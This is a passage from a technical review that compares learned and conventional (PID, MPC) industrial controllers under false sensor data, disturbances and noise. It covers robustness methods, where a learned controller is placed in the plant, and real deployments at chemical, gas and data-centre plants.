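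But the methods did find failures in other learned controllers. One method found failures in two of the learned engine controllers in every run, after six or seven simulations on average, and all four methods found failures in both parking controllers at the first attempt. The learned reactor controllers may therefore really be safer than the MPC under changing inputs, but confirming this would require a different search or a proof.

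The comparison put the conventional controllers at a disadvantage because the researchers used them as supplied with the simulation models, some of which were teaching examples. For the learned controllers, they tried several algorithms, network configurations and rewards, then selected the best. An engineer given the same time to retune the condenser's PID controller might have removed the overshoot.

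Combining the two types of controller sometimes helped. When Song and colleagues averaged the commands of the reactor's MPC and a learned controller, the search found a failure in at most one of 30 runs. When they instead chose between the two at random every second, it found 18 to 30 failures, depending on the search method.

A controller that handles real disturbances well can still handle false data poorly. As in the heated vessel example, a controller that corrects a steady disturbance more fully also passes on more of a steady sensor bias. The learned condenser controller could have beaten PID in these tests and still been equally or more vulnerable to a false pressure reading.

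The learned controllers' good results may also depend on the simulated plant matching the one used in training. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, searched for the smallest parameter change that made a learned controller break its requirements in each of six simulated systems. They found such changes in all six, including a water tank and a cruise control system. The change that made the cruise controller fail was a little over a third as large as the one that made the tank controller fail, with each parameter scaled to its permitted range. They didn't test conventional controllers, which can also fail when the plant changes.

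*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) compared a fixed PID controller, an ordinary learned policy and a learned policy with a PID controller built into it. In a simulated stirred reactor, the combined design tracked setpoint changes better than either alternative, especially outside the conditions covered in training. It also handled disturbances it hadn't seen in training better. This comparison, too, involved real changes in the process rather than false measurements.

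### Noisy and faulty sensors

Sensor noise is closer to falsified data than a plant disturbance is, but no attacker causes it. In *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020) simulated the six fuel tanks of a C-130 cargo plane. One tank could leak, and the controller opened and closed valves to keep the plane balanced. They added noise by multiplying each fuel-level reading by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

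Over 30 trials, the learned controller did much better than MPC:

| | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum imbalance | 147.66 | 75.17 |
| Average total imbalance over a trial | 1,972.89 | 721.57 |

The imbalance score can range from 0, when the two sides balance, to 600, when one side is full and the other empty.

But the MPC was unusually weak. It planned only one step ahead and, in this test, could consider only half the possible valve settings at each step. It also acted directly on the noisy readings, without the estimator that an industrial MPC normally uses to smooth them. The learned controller had the same restriction on valve settings, but it could look up to five steps ahead and retain information from earlier steps. Ahmed and colleagues attribute its advantage largely to this memory, because random errors average out over many measurements.

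Averaging wouldn't remove a constant 5% error that an attacker added to one tank's level reading. The learned controller estimated the value of each move with a weighted sum, not a neural network, so the experiment provides no evidence about the fragility of neural policies.

Sensor faults are common in heating and cooling. According to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), long-term sensor bias and drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in one common type of air supply unit. The framework aims to hold the temperature and save energy when a sensor is wrong by selecting a temperature value to trust and passing it to a learned controller. A PI loop or an MPC could use the same value, so a fair comparison would have to give it to them as well.

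*Recovery of cyber manufacturing systems from false data injection attacks on sensors* compared a learned recovery agent with a PID controller in two sensor attack scenarios. It reports significant improvements, measured by downtime, throughput and efficiency. However, restoring production after an attack is a different job from limiting the damage during one. A plant could use such an agent alongside ordinary PID loops, so the agent's success doesn't show that those loops should be replaced.

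### The studies side by side

No study listed here tests a PID loop, an MPC and a learned controller on the same continuous industrial process against an attacker who adapts to each. Dimitropoulos and colleagues included all three types of controller but used scripted attacks on a power grid. Garcés and colleagues also used scripted attacks, and their learned layer only adjusted PID or MPC settings. Shereen and colleagues adapted the attack to each controller, but their "MPC" was a form of integral control. The table also includes four studies without a conventional baseline because they cover weaknesses or defences that the direct comparisons do not.

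| Study | Simulated plant and controllers | Test | Finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shereen and colleagues | Microgrid; learned policies and two integral laws | False voltage and frequency, with attacks trained against each controller | Learned policies had much smaller voltage deviations | Weak attack search on learned policies; their tracking may be less accurate |
| Dimitropoulos and colleagues | Two-area grid; learned policy, PID, MPC and linear-quadratic regulator | Scripted false data | Only the learned policy restored the frequency | Only the learned policy had practised under attack |
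| Garcés and colleagues | First-order process; learned tuning of PID and MPC, with conventional benchmarks | Scripted drift, noise and frozen readings | MPC with learned tuning had the smallest deviations | Simple plant; learned layer confined to bounded settings |
| Song and colleagues | Nine systems; learned policies and built-in PID, PI or MPC | Random and deliberately chosen external inputs | Learned policies won on the condenser and tank, and failed on the wind turbine | No false measurements; conventional controllers used as supplied |
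| Ahmed and colleagues | Aircraft fuel tanks; learned controller and MPC | Leaks and random sensor noise | Learned controller had about half the maximum imbalance | MPC planned one step ahead and had no estimator |
| *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* | Stirred reactor; PID, learned policy and a combination | New set points and disturbances | The combination tracked best | No false measurements |
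| *Recovery of cyber manufacturing systems from false data injection attacks on sensors* | Manufacturing system; learned recovery agent and PID | Two sensor attack scenarios | Recovery agent performed better | Measures recovery, not resistance during an attack |
| Chung and Zhang | Distribution network; learned policy | Gradient-guided false voltages | Over eight times as many voltage violations | No conventional baseline |
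| Dini and colleagues | Grid frequency control; learned policies | Small false-data perturbations | Proposed retraining for greater resilience | No conventional baseline |
| *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* | Building; learned policy with a choice of temperature values | Sensor faults | Aims to hold temperature and save energy | No conventional baseline with the same protection |
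| Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues | Six systems; learned policies | Changes in plant parameters | Found failures in all six | No false measurements or conventional baseline |

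## Can a learned controller be given bounded responses?

Designers can limit how far a learned controller's command moves when its measurements are wrong. For some plants, they can also prove that the controller will bring the plant to its target. However, most of these proofs assume correct measurements, and a tank can still slowly overflow even when each command is limited.

The main methods are limiting the policy's slope, training it against a simulated attacker, correcting its commands before they reach the plant, and checking the finished network mathematically.

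### Limiting the slope

A policy's Lipschitz constant is its largest slope, the most that the command can change per unit of change in the measurements. If the constant is at most L and the measurement error Δy is no larger than e, then

|π(y + Δy) − π(y)| ≤ L · e.

This bound holds everywhere, even for large errors, whereas the Jacobian describes the slope at only one point. With L at 100 percentage points of valve opening per metre, an error of 20 centimetres moves the valve by at most 20 points, which is how far the proportional term of the PI controller would move it. The limit rules out the earlier tank policy whose slope jumped to 1,600 once the error passed 25 centimetres.

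With several sensors, e is usually the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The linear controller with 30 inputs, each weighted by 0.1, has an L of 0.1 · √30 = 0.55. Shifting every input by 0.02 makes e equal to 0.02 · √30 = 0.11, so L · e is 0.06, the worst case calculated earlier. The two-sensor policy with weights of 1,000 and −900 has an L of about 1,345, compared with 71 for weights of 50 and 50. Limiting L to 100 would exclude the first policy and allow the second.

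Designers limit a network's slope by limiting the slope of each layer, because the whole network can never be steeper than the product of its layers' limits. Three layers limited to a slope of 2 each give a network with a slope of at most 8. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that checking an output's robustness then takes only one pass through the network. But the product can greatly overstate the true slope, because the steepest directions of successive layers rarely line up. A designer who relies on it may end up with a needlessly sluggish policy.

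*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) found that policies with small limits on their slope were significantly more robust to disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks. Tighter slope estimates and more flexible layers together gave finer control over the trade-off between performance and robustness than an older method. The paper leaves open whether the benefits carry over to real robots. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) warns that using one limit for all conditions can keep a policy from reaching the best solution. For example, a policy controlling the level in a tank might need to respond more sharply to changes near the rim than elsewhere.

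The bound limits each command separately, but the plant responds to the combined effect of all of them. With L at 100, a policy without memory can still let the two-square-metre tank overflow 500 seconds after the measurement freezes at 1.8 metres. With L at 10, the overflow takes at least 83 minutes, but the policy corrects real disturbances as poorly as the gentle controller did.

For a controller with memory, the bound has to cover whole sequences. *React to Surprises* (2025) defines a bound in which the difference between two output sequences, measured by its total energy over time, is at most a fixed multiple γ of the difference between the input sequences. A PI controller on its own has no finite γ, because a constant error makes its integral term grow forever, but the closed loop can have one. If the controller is accurate, the closed loop's γ from measurement error to true level cannot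 be below 1, because a constant measurement bias shifts the true level by the same amount.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training exposes the policy to falsified measurements while it learns. Chung and Zhang retrained their voltage controller this way. They let the policy learn normal operation for the first 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, then introduced attacks with a probability of one half.

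| Training | Reward without an attack (closer to zero is better) | Voltage violations, one-step attack | Voltage violations, attack of up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Attacks of up to 20 steps | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

In normal operation, the robust policies scored slightly better than the ordinary policy, which had 650 violations even without an attack and learned more slowly. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the robust policies explore more during training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better training in general.

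The 257 violations show that a policy hardened against a weak attack can still fail under a stronger one. The test attacks also had the same size limit as the training attacks, so the zeros don't show what a larger error or a frozen reading would do.

In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that also learned. They simulated two wind turbines in line with the wind. A central policy could turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind to steer its wake past the rear one and raise total power. The attacker could falsify wind speed by up to 4 metres a second, wind direction by up to 10 degrees, turbine angle by up to 20 degrees and power by up to 0.5 megawatts. It could change each error by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds.

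In the most successful scheme, the researchers alternated between training the policy and training the attacker, each against the other's latest version. Even under the worst attack in the final comparison, the best resulting policy produced 7.9% more power than turbines that just face the wind. A policy trained with random noise and constant biases produced 39% less. In one attack on that policy, a false reading of zero power from the rear turbine, together with other false values, led it to command angles that would probably break a real turbine.

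The 7.9% is the worst result against a few selected attackers, so it isn't guaranteed to hold against others. In the wider tests, the attackers from this scheme consistently beat the policies they had trained against. Some later policies had also lost the ability to handle true measurements or ordinary noise. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results.

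They also tested a conventional controller that chooses the turbine angles by optimising a wake model. False readings could remove its power gain but couldn't push power below the baseline, because the controller applied its chosen angles relative to the true wind direction, which the attacker couldn't alter. Under several attacks it produced almost exactly the baseline power. A learned policy could also use a protected wind-direction reference.

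Training cannot overcome every attack, because some attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best possible policy, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out. A slow drift in a tank's only level sensor is one such attack. Training against an attacker also gives no bound on the loss of reward, according to *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which instead derives one from the policy's Lipschitz constant.

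### Correcting commands before they reach the plant

In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) let a network propose any command but replace it if it could destabilise the plant. Their test uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For the tank, V could be (h − r)². If V keeps falling at a fixed relative rate, the plant must approach its target.

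The method has three steps:

1. Design a robust linear controller by conventional means, which also yields a suitable V.
2. At each state, work out the set of commands that make V fall fast enough under the worst disturbance allowed. The linear controller's own command always belongs to this set.
3. If the network's command lies outside the set, replace it with the nearest command inside.

Donti and colleagues tested this on five simulated systems and computed a separate damaging disturbance for each controller. The ordinary linear controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), and the robust one was a version designed for the worst disturbance. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) in normal conditions, then under the damaging disturbance.

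| System | Ordinary LQR | Ordinary policy (PPO) | Policy trained against an adversary | Robust LQR | Corrected policy (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first | 373 / unstable | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, second | 278 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 36.3 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
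| Quadrotor | 5.4 / unstable | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 4.59 / unstable | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The ordinary linear controller became unstable on all five systems, and the ordinary policy became unstable on three. The robust linear controller and the corrected policy stayed stable on all five, and the corrected policy had a lower loss than the robust linear controller in normal conditions. Adversarial training helped on three systems but failed on the two synthetic ones. A robust MPC stayed stable on every system except the quadrotor, where Donti and colleagues attribute the instability to numerical problems.

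A stable controller can still perform poorly under attack. In the microgrid, the corrected policy's loss under the damaging disturbance was nine times the robust linear controller's.

These disturbances acted on the plant's dynamics, and every controller received the true state. False measurements would undermine the correction. Suppose the tank's level is 2.5 metres but the measurement is frozen at 1.8 metres. At 1.8 metres, V falls only if the inflow exceeds the outflow, so the correction allows only valve openings above 50%. If the network had a second sensor and correctly output a command to close the valve, the correction would override it and keep filling the tank.

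A designer could require commands that are safe for every true level within 20 centimetres of the measurement. But if the measurement is 1.9 metres, the true level could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.1 metres, and no single valve opening moves both extremes towards the two-metre set point. The designer can then guarantee only that the level comes within 20 centimetres of the set point, which is as far as a constant 20-centimetre bias would shift it.

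### Checking a finished network

Verification tries to prove a property for every state in a region, which random tests cannot do. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) first proves that the Lyapunov function V falls at each step throughout a region. It then finds a value c such that the plant can never leave the set of states where V is below c. Every path that starts in this set leads to the target, but the proof gives no guarantee for paths that start outside it.

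An attacker can invalidate the proof by falsifying measurements, without changing the network. The proof covers a loop in which the policy receives the true state x and outputs π(x), but when the measurement is off by Δx, the policy outputs π(x + Δx). To cover that case, a verifier would have to show that V falls for every permitted Δx whenever the plant is far enough from its target.

A stability proof may also not hold for the real plant. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verification programs try to prove the stability of a learned controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. A small neural network approximates the quadrotor's motion, so a proof applies only to the approximation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a version closer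 to an industrial loop, where a second network estimates the state from measurements.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves a different property, that any two paths within a region converge. It does not limit the commands or prove that the plant stays in the region, and leaves both tasks to future work. Both matter for a valve, which cannot open beyond 100%.

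According to *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023), the proofs also become intractable for networks with many parameters, so networks built for control are often much smaller than those used for tasks such as image classification. The proofs can be too conservative as well. Many networks use the function tanh, and a common method assumes only that its output lies between zero and its input. For an input of 3, the true output is 0.995, but the proof has to allow for anything from 0 to 3.

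Newton and Papachristodoulou replace tanh with 4x/(x² + 4), which a proof can represent exactly. The two functions are close for small inputs, but the replacement peaks at 1 when x is 2, then falls to 0.38 when x is 10. A unit using it may therefore respond less to a large false reading than to a moderate one, and a designer would need to check whether that helps or harms.

Designers can also prepare for verification during training. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a method that trains the controller and its certificate together, so designers don't have to verify a network that was trained without verification in mind.

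### Rewriting a PI controller

Designers can also make conventional controllers more robust. Huisman and colleagues restructure a controller, without changing its normal behaviour, by using sensors that measure different but physically related quantities.

In the heated vessel, for example, the original PI controller stores its accumulated error, I. The rewritten controller stores I + F·y instead, where F is a number the designer chooses. It updates this sum using the present error and the model's prediction of how y will change, then subtracts F·y when it calculates the heater power. As long as the measurements match the model, the added and subtracted terms cancel, so the heater receives the same commands as it would from the original controller.

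A sensor bias b or a real disturbance upsets the cancellation. Let d be the temperature change that a steady disturbance would cause without control, and let f be −F divided by the vessel's time constant. The temperature then settles at

T = r − (1 − f) · b + f · d.

The original PI controller has f = 0. With f at 0.2, a sensor that reads 5 degrees too high leaves the vessel 4 degrees too cold instead of 5. But a colder feed that would lower the temperature by 10 degrees if uncorrected leaves the vessel 2 degrees too cold, whereas the original controller would correct it fully. The fraction of the sensor error that reaches the vessel (0.8) and the fraction of the disturbance that remains (0.2) add up to one, as they did for the static law. The rewritten controller still reaches every set point exactly when there is no bias or disturbance, which is how Huisman and colleagues define normal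 behaviour.

They applied the method to a process with four connected tanks, in which two PI loops control the levels of the lower two. The attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector, and keeps the residual below the alarm threshold. The score describes the size of a region that is certain to contain every state the attacker can cause, so lower is better:

| Falsified sensors | Original PI | Rewritten PI | Reduction |
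|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| Tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| Tanks 1 and 4 | 85,365 | 75,793 | 11% |
| Tanks 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

The score is a sum of squared distances, so a 16% reduction shrinks the region's typical width by only about 8%. The choice of sensor mattered far more, because the original controller doesn't use the sensor on tank 4. The method also needs level sensors on all four tanks, while the original loops use only two. The designer has to decide in advance which sensors an attacker might falsify. When Huisman and colleagues simulated a small oscillating error on tank 1, the rewritten controller disturbed tanks 1 and 4 less but tanks 2 and 3 more.

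Other conventional designs differ much more, as the two Tennessee Eastman control schemes tested by Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues did.

### What robustness costs

A controller designed for the worst case usually performs worse in ordinary conditions. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated limits on this loss of performance for linear plants. Their controller minimises squared deviations and control effort while an opponent disturbs the plant. A parameter γ sets how heavily the design penalises the opponent's effort. When γ is very large, the opponent has a negligible effect and the result is the ordinary optimal controller.

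Lee and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the robust controller's extra cost when no opponent is present. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ when γ is large, so halving γ to prepare the controller for a stronger opponent raises them about sixteenfold.

The performance lost by making a controller robust also depends on the plant. The upper bound on this loss grows when the actuators have little influence over part of the plant's state, and the lower bound grows when disturbances strongly affect the loop. In a simulated example with two state variables, weakening the actuator's influence on one of them widened the performance gap between the ordinary and robust controllers. In a simulation of a Boeing 747, the robust controller performed nearly as well as the ordinary one under random noise, and best of the four designs tested when the opponent was also active.

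Ordinary optimal control can be very fragile. Lee and colleagues cite John Doyle, who showed in 1978 that an optimal linear controller combined with an optimal estimator can fail after a tiny change in the plant. Like Donti and colleagues, they analyze disturbances to the plant when the full state is measured correctly. They leave imperfect measurements for future work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that robustness to false observations does not have to reduce performance. They prove that the best ordinary policy is also the most robust one if the falsification never changes which action is best. They argue that exceptions to this condition are rare in complex tasks, and that ordinary training produces fragile policies because it minimises the average error instead of the largest.

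The proof assumes a limited set of actions, as in a video game, where a slightly altered picture rarely changes the best move. In a level loop, the best valve opening changes with every centimetre of level. Even if the valve could only open or shut, a good controller would keep the level near the switching point most of the time, so a small change in the measurement would often change the best action.

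### Does the design method matter more than learning?

Donti and colleagues' results suggest that, for disturbances to the plant, whether a controller is robust by design predicts its stability better than whether it is learned. Robustness to false measurements also varies widely among learned controllers. Chung and Zhang's changes to training cut violations under the stronger attack from 5,437 to zero, and one of the two wind-farm policies did better than the baseline while the other did worse.

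None of these studies compares a robust learned policy with an equally robust PI controller or MPC when both receive false measurements. The resilient MPC with stored moves would be suitable for this comparison. The design method could plausibly explain many of the differences between controllers, but nobody has measured how much difference remains when both are designed to be robust.

A guarantee is still usually harder to obtain for a learned controller. For a linear controller on a linear plant, standard software can use a few matrices to bound the effect of false data, as Huisman and colleagues did. A comparable proof for a neural policy usually requires a small network, a limited region and an accurate model. The corrected policies of Donti and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty, but their guarantee comes from a conventional linear controller that an engineer has to design first.

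## Does it matter where in the plant the learned controller sits?

Where a learned controller sits matters a great deal if it is the only controller using the falsified sensor. If it moves a valve directly, it can move the valve anywhere in its range. If it only chooses a PID loop's set point or gains, it can do much less harm, because the loop still acts on true measurements. Most of this protection disappears if the loop also uses the falsified sensor.

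### One false reading in three arrangements

Take the two-square-metre tank again, with the water at its two-metre set point, an outflow of 10 litres a second and a valve that admits up to 20. The tank now also has a flow meter on its outlet. A learned policy reads both sensors and does one of three jobs:

- It moves the valve, anywhere from closed to fully open.
- It chooses the set point of a PI loop, between 1.8 and 2.2 metres.
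- It adjusts the gain and integral time of a PI loop, each between half and twice its normal value.

The PI loop reads only the level. Its normal settings are a gain of 100 percentage points of valve opening per metre and an integral time of 200 seconds.

The table shows what happens when an attacker falsifies one sensor and the policy responds in the most harmful way that its limits allow:

| What the policy controls | Level frozen at 1.8 m | Level reads 0.2 m too low | Flow meter false, level true |
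|---|---|---|---|
| The valve | Overflow after 200 s | Overflow after 200 s | Overflow after 200 s |
| The set point | Overflow after 205 s | Settles at 2.4 m | Peaks at 2.29 m |
| The gain and integral time | Overflow after 203 s | Settles at 2.2 m | Settles at 2.0 m |
| Nothing (PI loop alone) | Overflow after 290 s | Settles at 2.2 m | Settles at 2.0 m |

With the level reading frozen, the overflow times of the three arrangements differ by only five seconds. A policy that moves the valve can open it fully at once. If the policy can only raise the set point, to a limit of 2.2 metres, doing so doubles the PI loop's error to 0.4 metres. The proportional term opens the valve to 90% and the integral term opens it fully 50 seconds later, so the tank overflows even though the set point stays within its limit.

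Falsifying the flow meter, for example to show that demand has doubled, gives a very different result. A policy that moves the valve could then flood the tank if it learned in training to give the flow meter more weight than the level sensor. A policy that chooses the set point could at most switch it between 1.8 and 2.2 metres at the worst moments. The water would then peak at 2.29 metres, because the PI loop still receives the true level.

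A policy that adjusts the gains cannot shift the level permanently, as long as every permitted setting keeps the loop stable. That condition needs checking, because a high gain can make a loop with long delays oscillate. The valve can also jump if the loop stores the accumulated error and multiplies it by the gain afterwards. Doubling the gain then doubles the 50 points that hold the valve half open, so the valve opens fully even though the level is right. Storing the integral term with the gain already applied, as the table assumes, avoids this jump.

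The top row gives the worst that any policy could do, and many would do better, such as the slope-limited policy described earlier.

### Safeguards that depend on the same sensor

The same distinction applies to the other safeguards that engineers put around a learned controller:

| Safeguard | Only the flow meter is false | The level measurement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the set point | Keep the true level close to the permitted range | Apply only to the measured level |
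| Limits on how fast the valve moves | Delay the harm | Delay the harm, but also the recovery |
| Operator approval | Operators can compare the command with the true level | Operators may approve a harmful command because their screen shows the false level |
| Fallback to a PI loop | Restores normal control | The PI loop makes the same mistake |
| Shutdown triggered by the same level sensor | Works | May never trigger |
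| Shutdown triggered by a separate level switch | Works | Works |

A fallback also needs a trigger. Suppose the plant returns to the PI loop whenever the measured level is more than 30 centimetres from the set point. A measurement frozen at 1.8 metres is only 20 centimetres from it, so the plant never switches back.

Operator approval works best on slow processes. If someone has to approve every change to the valve, a false reading cannot open it in seconds. But the operator needs another way to check the level, such as a sight glass on the side of the tank.

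A separate switch at 2.8 metres would protect the tank in every case in the first table, provided it closes its own shut-off valve. With the inlet fully open, the water takes 40 seconds to rise from the switch to the rim, so the shut-off valve has to close within that time. If the switch only sent a request to the ordinary control system, an attacker who had taken over that system could ignore it.

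### More sensors can help or hurt

A learned policy often reads many more sensors than a PID loop. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of any given sensor, independently of the others. A PID loop with one sensor then has a 1% chance of receiving false data, while a policy with 50 sensors has about a 40% chance of receiving it from at least one of them.

Redundant sensors can instead lower the risk. If a controller uses the middle of three level readings, and each sensor has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls two or more is only about 0.03%. Extra sensors therefore help if they can outvote a false one, but increase the risk if any single false value can move the valve. If one intrusion exposes all the sensors, the risk is 1% with either design.

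A policy can learn to use redundant measurements without being programmed to. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for the chillers that cool large buildings. It read 50 measurements, some of them redundant. When only one chiller was running, the temperature at its outlet should have matched the temperature in the shared pipe downstream. The two readings often disagreed because the sensors had drifted, and the difference jumped when someone recalibrated them. Luo and colleagues found that the policy tolerated some miscalibration and had learned to correct for it.

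That tolerance covers errors like those in the training data. An attacker can choose a different error, and a policy may also learn badly balanced weights for overlapping sensors, as in the earlier two-sensor example. The chiller controller retrained every day on all the data collected so far, at about 300 samples a day, so a false reading that lasted for days would enter the training data. The policy might then learn to allow for the error, or it might learn something wrong about the plant. False measurements can't permanently change the behaviour of a PI loop with fixed settings in this way, because it doesn't retrain.

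### Two valves at a chemical plant in Japan

The best-documented learned controller that operates valves directly is at a synthetic-rubber materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller, which moves two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene.

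Operators used to adjust these valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. PID and more advanced controllers had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. ENEOS deliberately chose a job that conventional control did badly and left its working PID loops alone.

The engineers introduced the controller in stages:

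1. They trained it on a simulator of the plant.
2. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted.
4. They let it move the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. (Interlocks are automatic rules that block an action or stop equipment under unsafe conditions.)

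Operators can switch the AI model off at any time and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference.

Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) then announced the controller's formal adoption, which it called the world's first for reinforcement learning that directly controls a plant. Steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura said the model had caused no problems.

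This is good evidence that a learned controller can run part of a real plant for years. The published accounts cover a 40 °C range in outdoor temperature, changing feedstock and maintenance shutdowns, but they don't report any tests with falsified measurements. They also don't specify whether the interlocks have their own level sensors. Most of the information comes from Yokogawa, which sells the system and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

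Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, but operators who are used to surprising moves may be slower to question one caused by a false reading.

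The controller also may not have the weaknesses of a deep neural network. It uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, and kernel methods usually compute their output as a weighted sum of fixed functions. Lawrence and colleagues list a closely related algorithm under methods that use linear approximation, separately from deep reinforcement learning. The experiments on neural policies for batteries and robots therefore apply to this controller only indirectly.

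### A gas plant, data centres and buildings

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were directly running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which uses a liquid called amine to clean natural gas. The company trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

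In data centres, learned controllers have mostly managed cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google used in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system chose the actions expected to save the most energy within its safety limits.

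Google had eight safeguards, including these:

- The system discarded actions when it was unsure of their effects.
- It checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and a local control system at the data centre checked them again.
- If the system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state.
- Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

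Google also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, but still cut cooling energy by about 30%. A local check can reject an extreme command whatever caused it. However, Gamble and Gao don't say whether the local checks used separate sensors, so a command that looked reasonable given a false temperature might have passed both checks.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could have been a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's system. The label matters little here, because both systems used neural networks to predict the results of many possible actions from sensor readings, and false readings could distort those predictions.

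The chiller controller was a learned layer above conventional control. It chose temperatures, flow rates and which machines to run, and conventional controllers carried out most of these choices. The building's control system checked each action for safety and could change it. In three-month trials at a university and a mixed-use building, the learned controller cut energy use by 9% and 13% compared with the usual rules.

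The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future measurements, such as a maximum water temperature. The software excluded any action that broke an action limit, so those limits were absolute. The measurement limits were less certain. For these, the controller predicted each action's effects and rejected the action if the prediction plus a safety margin exceeded the limit. A false measurement can make that prediction wrong, as it can in MPC, but it cannot move a command outside a fixed range.

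Researchers have since emphasized such corrections more. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned by imitation, and a separate step that corrected its actions afterwards. This design broke temperature limits far less often than one that only learned to avoid penalties.

### How common is direct neural control?

Direct neural control of process plants still appears to be rare in 2026. In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) write that, despite its successes, the method hasn't been widely adopted in industry, unlike PID and MPC. They add that engineers develop and test most such controllers only in simulation, and that studies measure performance in incompatible ways. They don't say how many plants use the method.

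Among the working examples above, the chemical plant and the gas plant use a kernel method, and the chiller controller used neural networks but mainly chose set points. Industry therefore has the least experience with the combination that was most worrying in the earlier experiments, a neural policy that reads many sensors and moves actuators directly.

### Attackers are targeting conventional controllers

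In August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run control loops and other automation in factories, power systems and waterworks. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who used AI to write tools that looked like ordinary monitoring software but could read and change the data and programs in poorly protected controllers.

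The agencies believe the attackers were mainly studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. An attack could interrupt production, damage equipment, injure people or cut off public services. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), the activity is probably linked to the reported targeting of water systems in several US states by suspected Iranian state-backed hackers.

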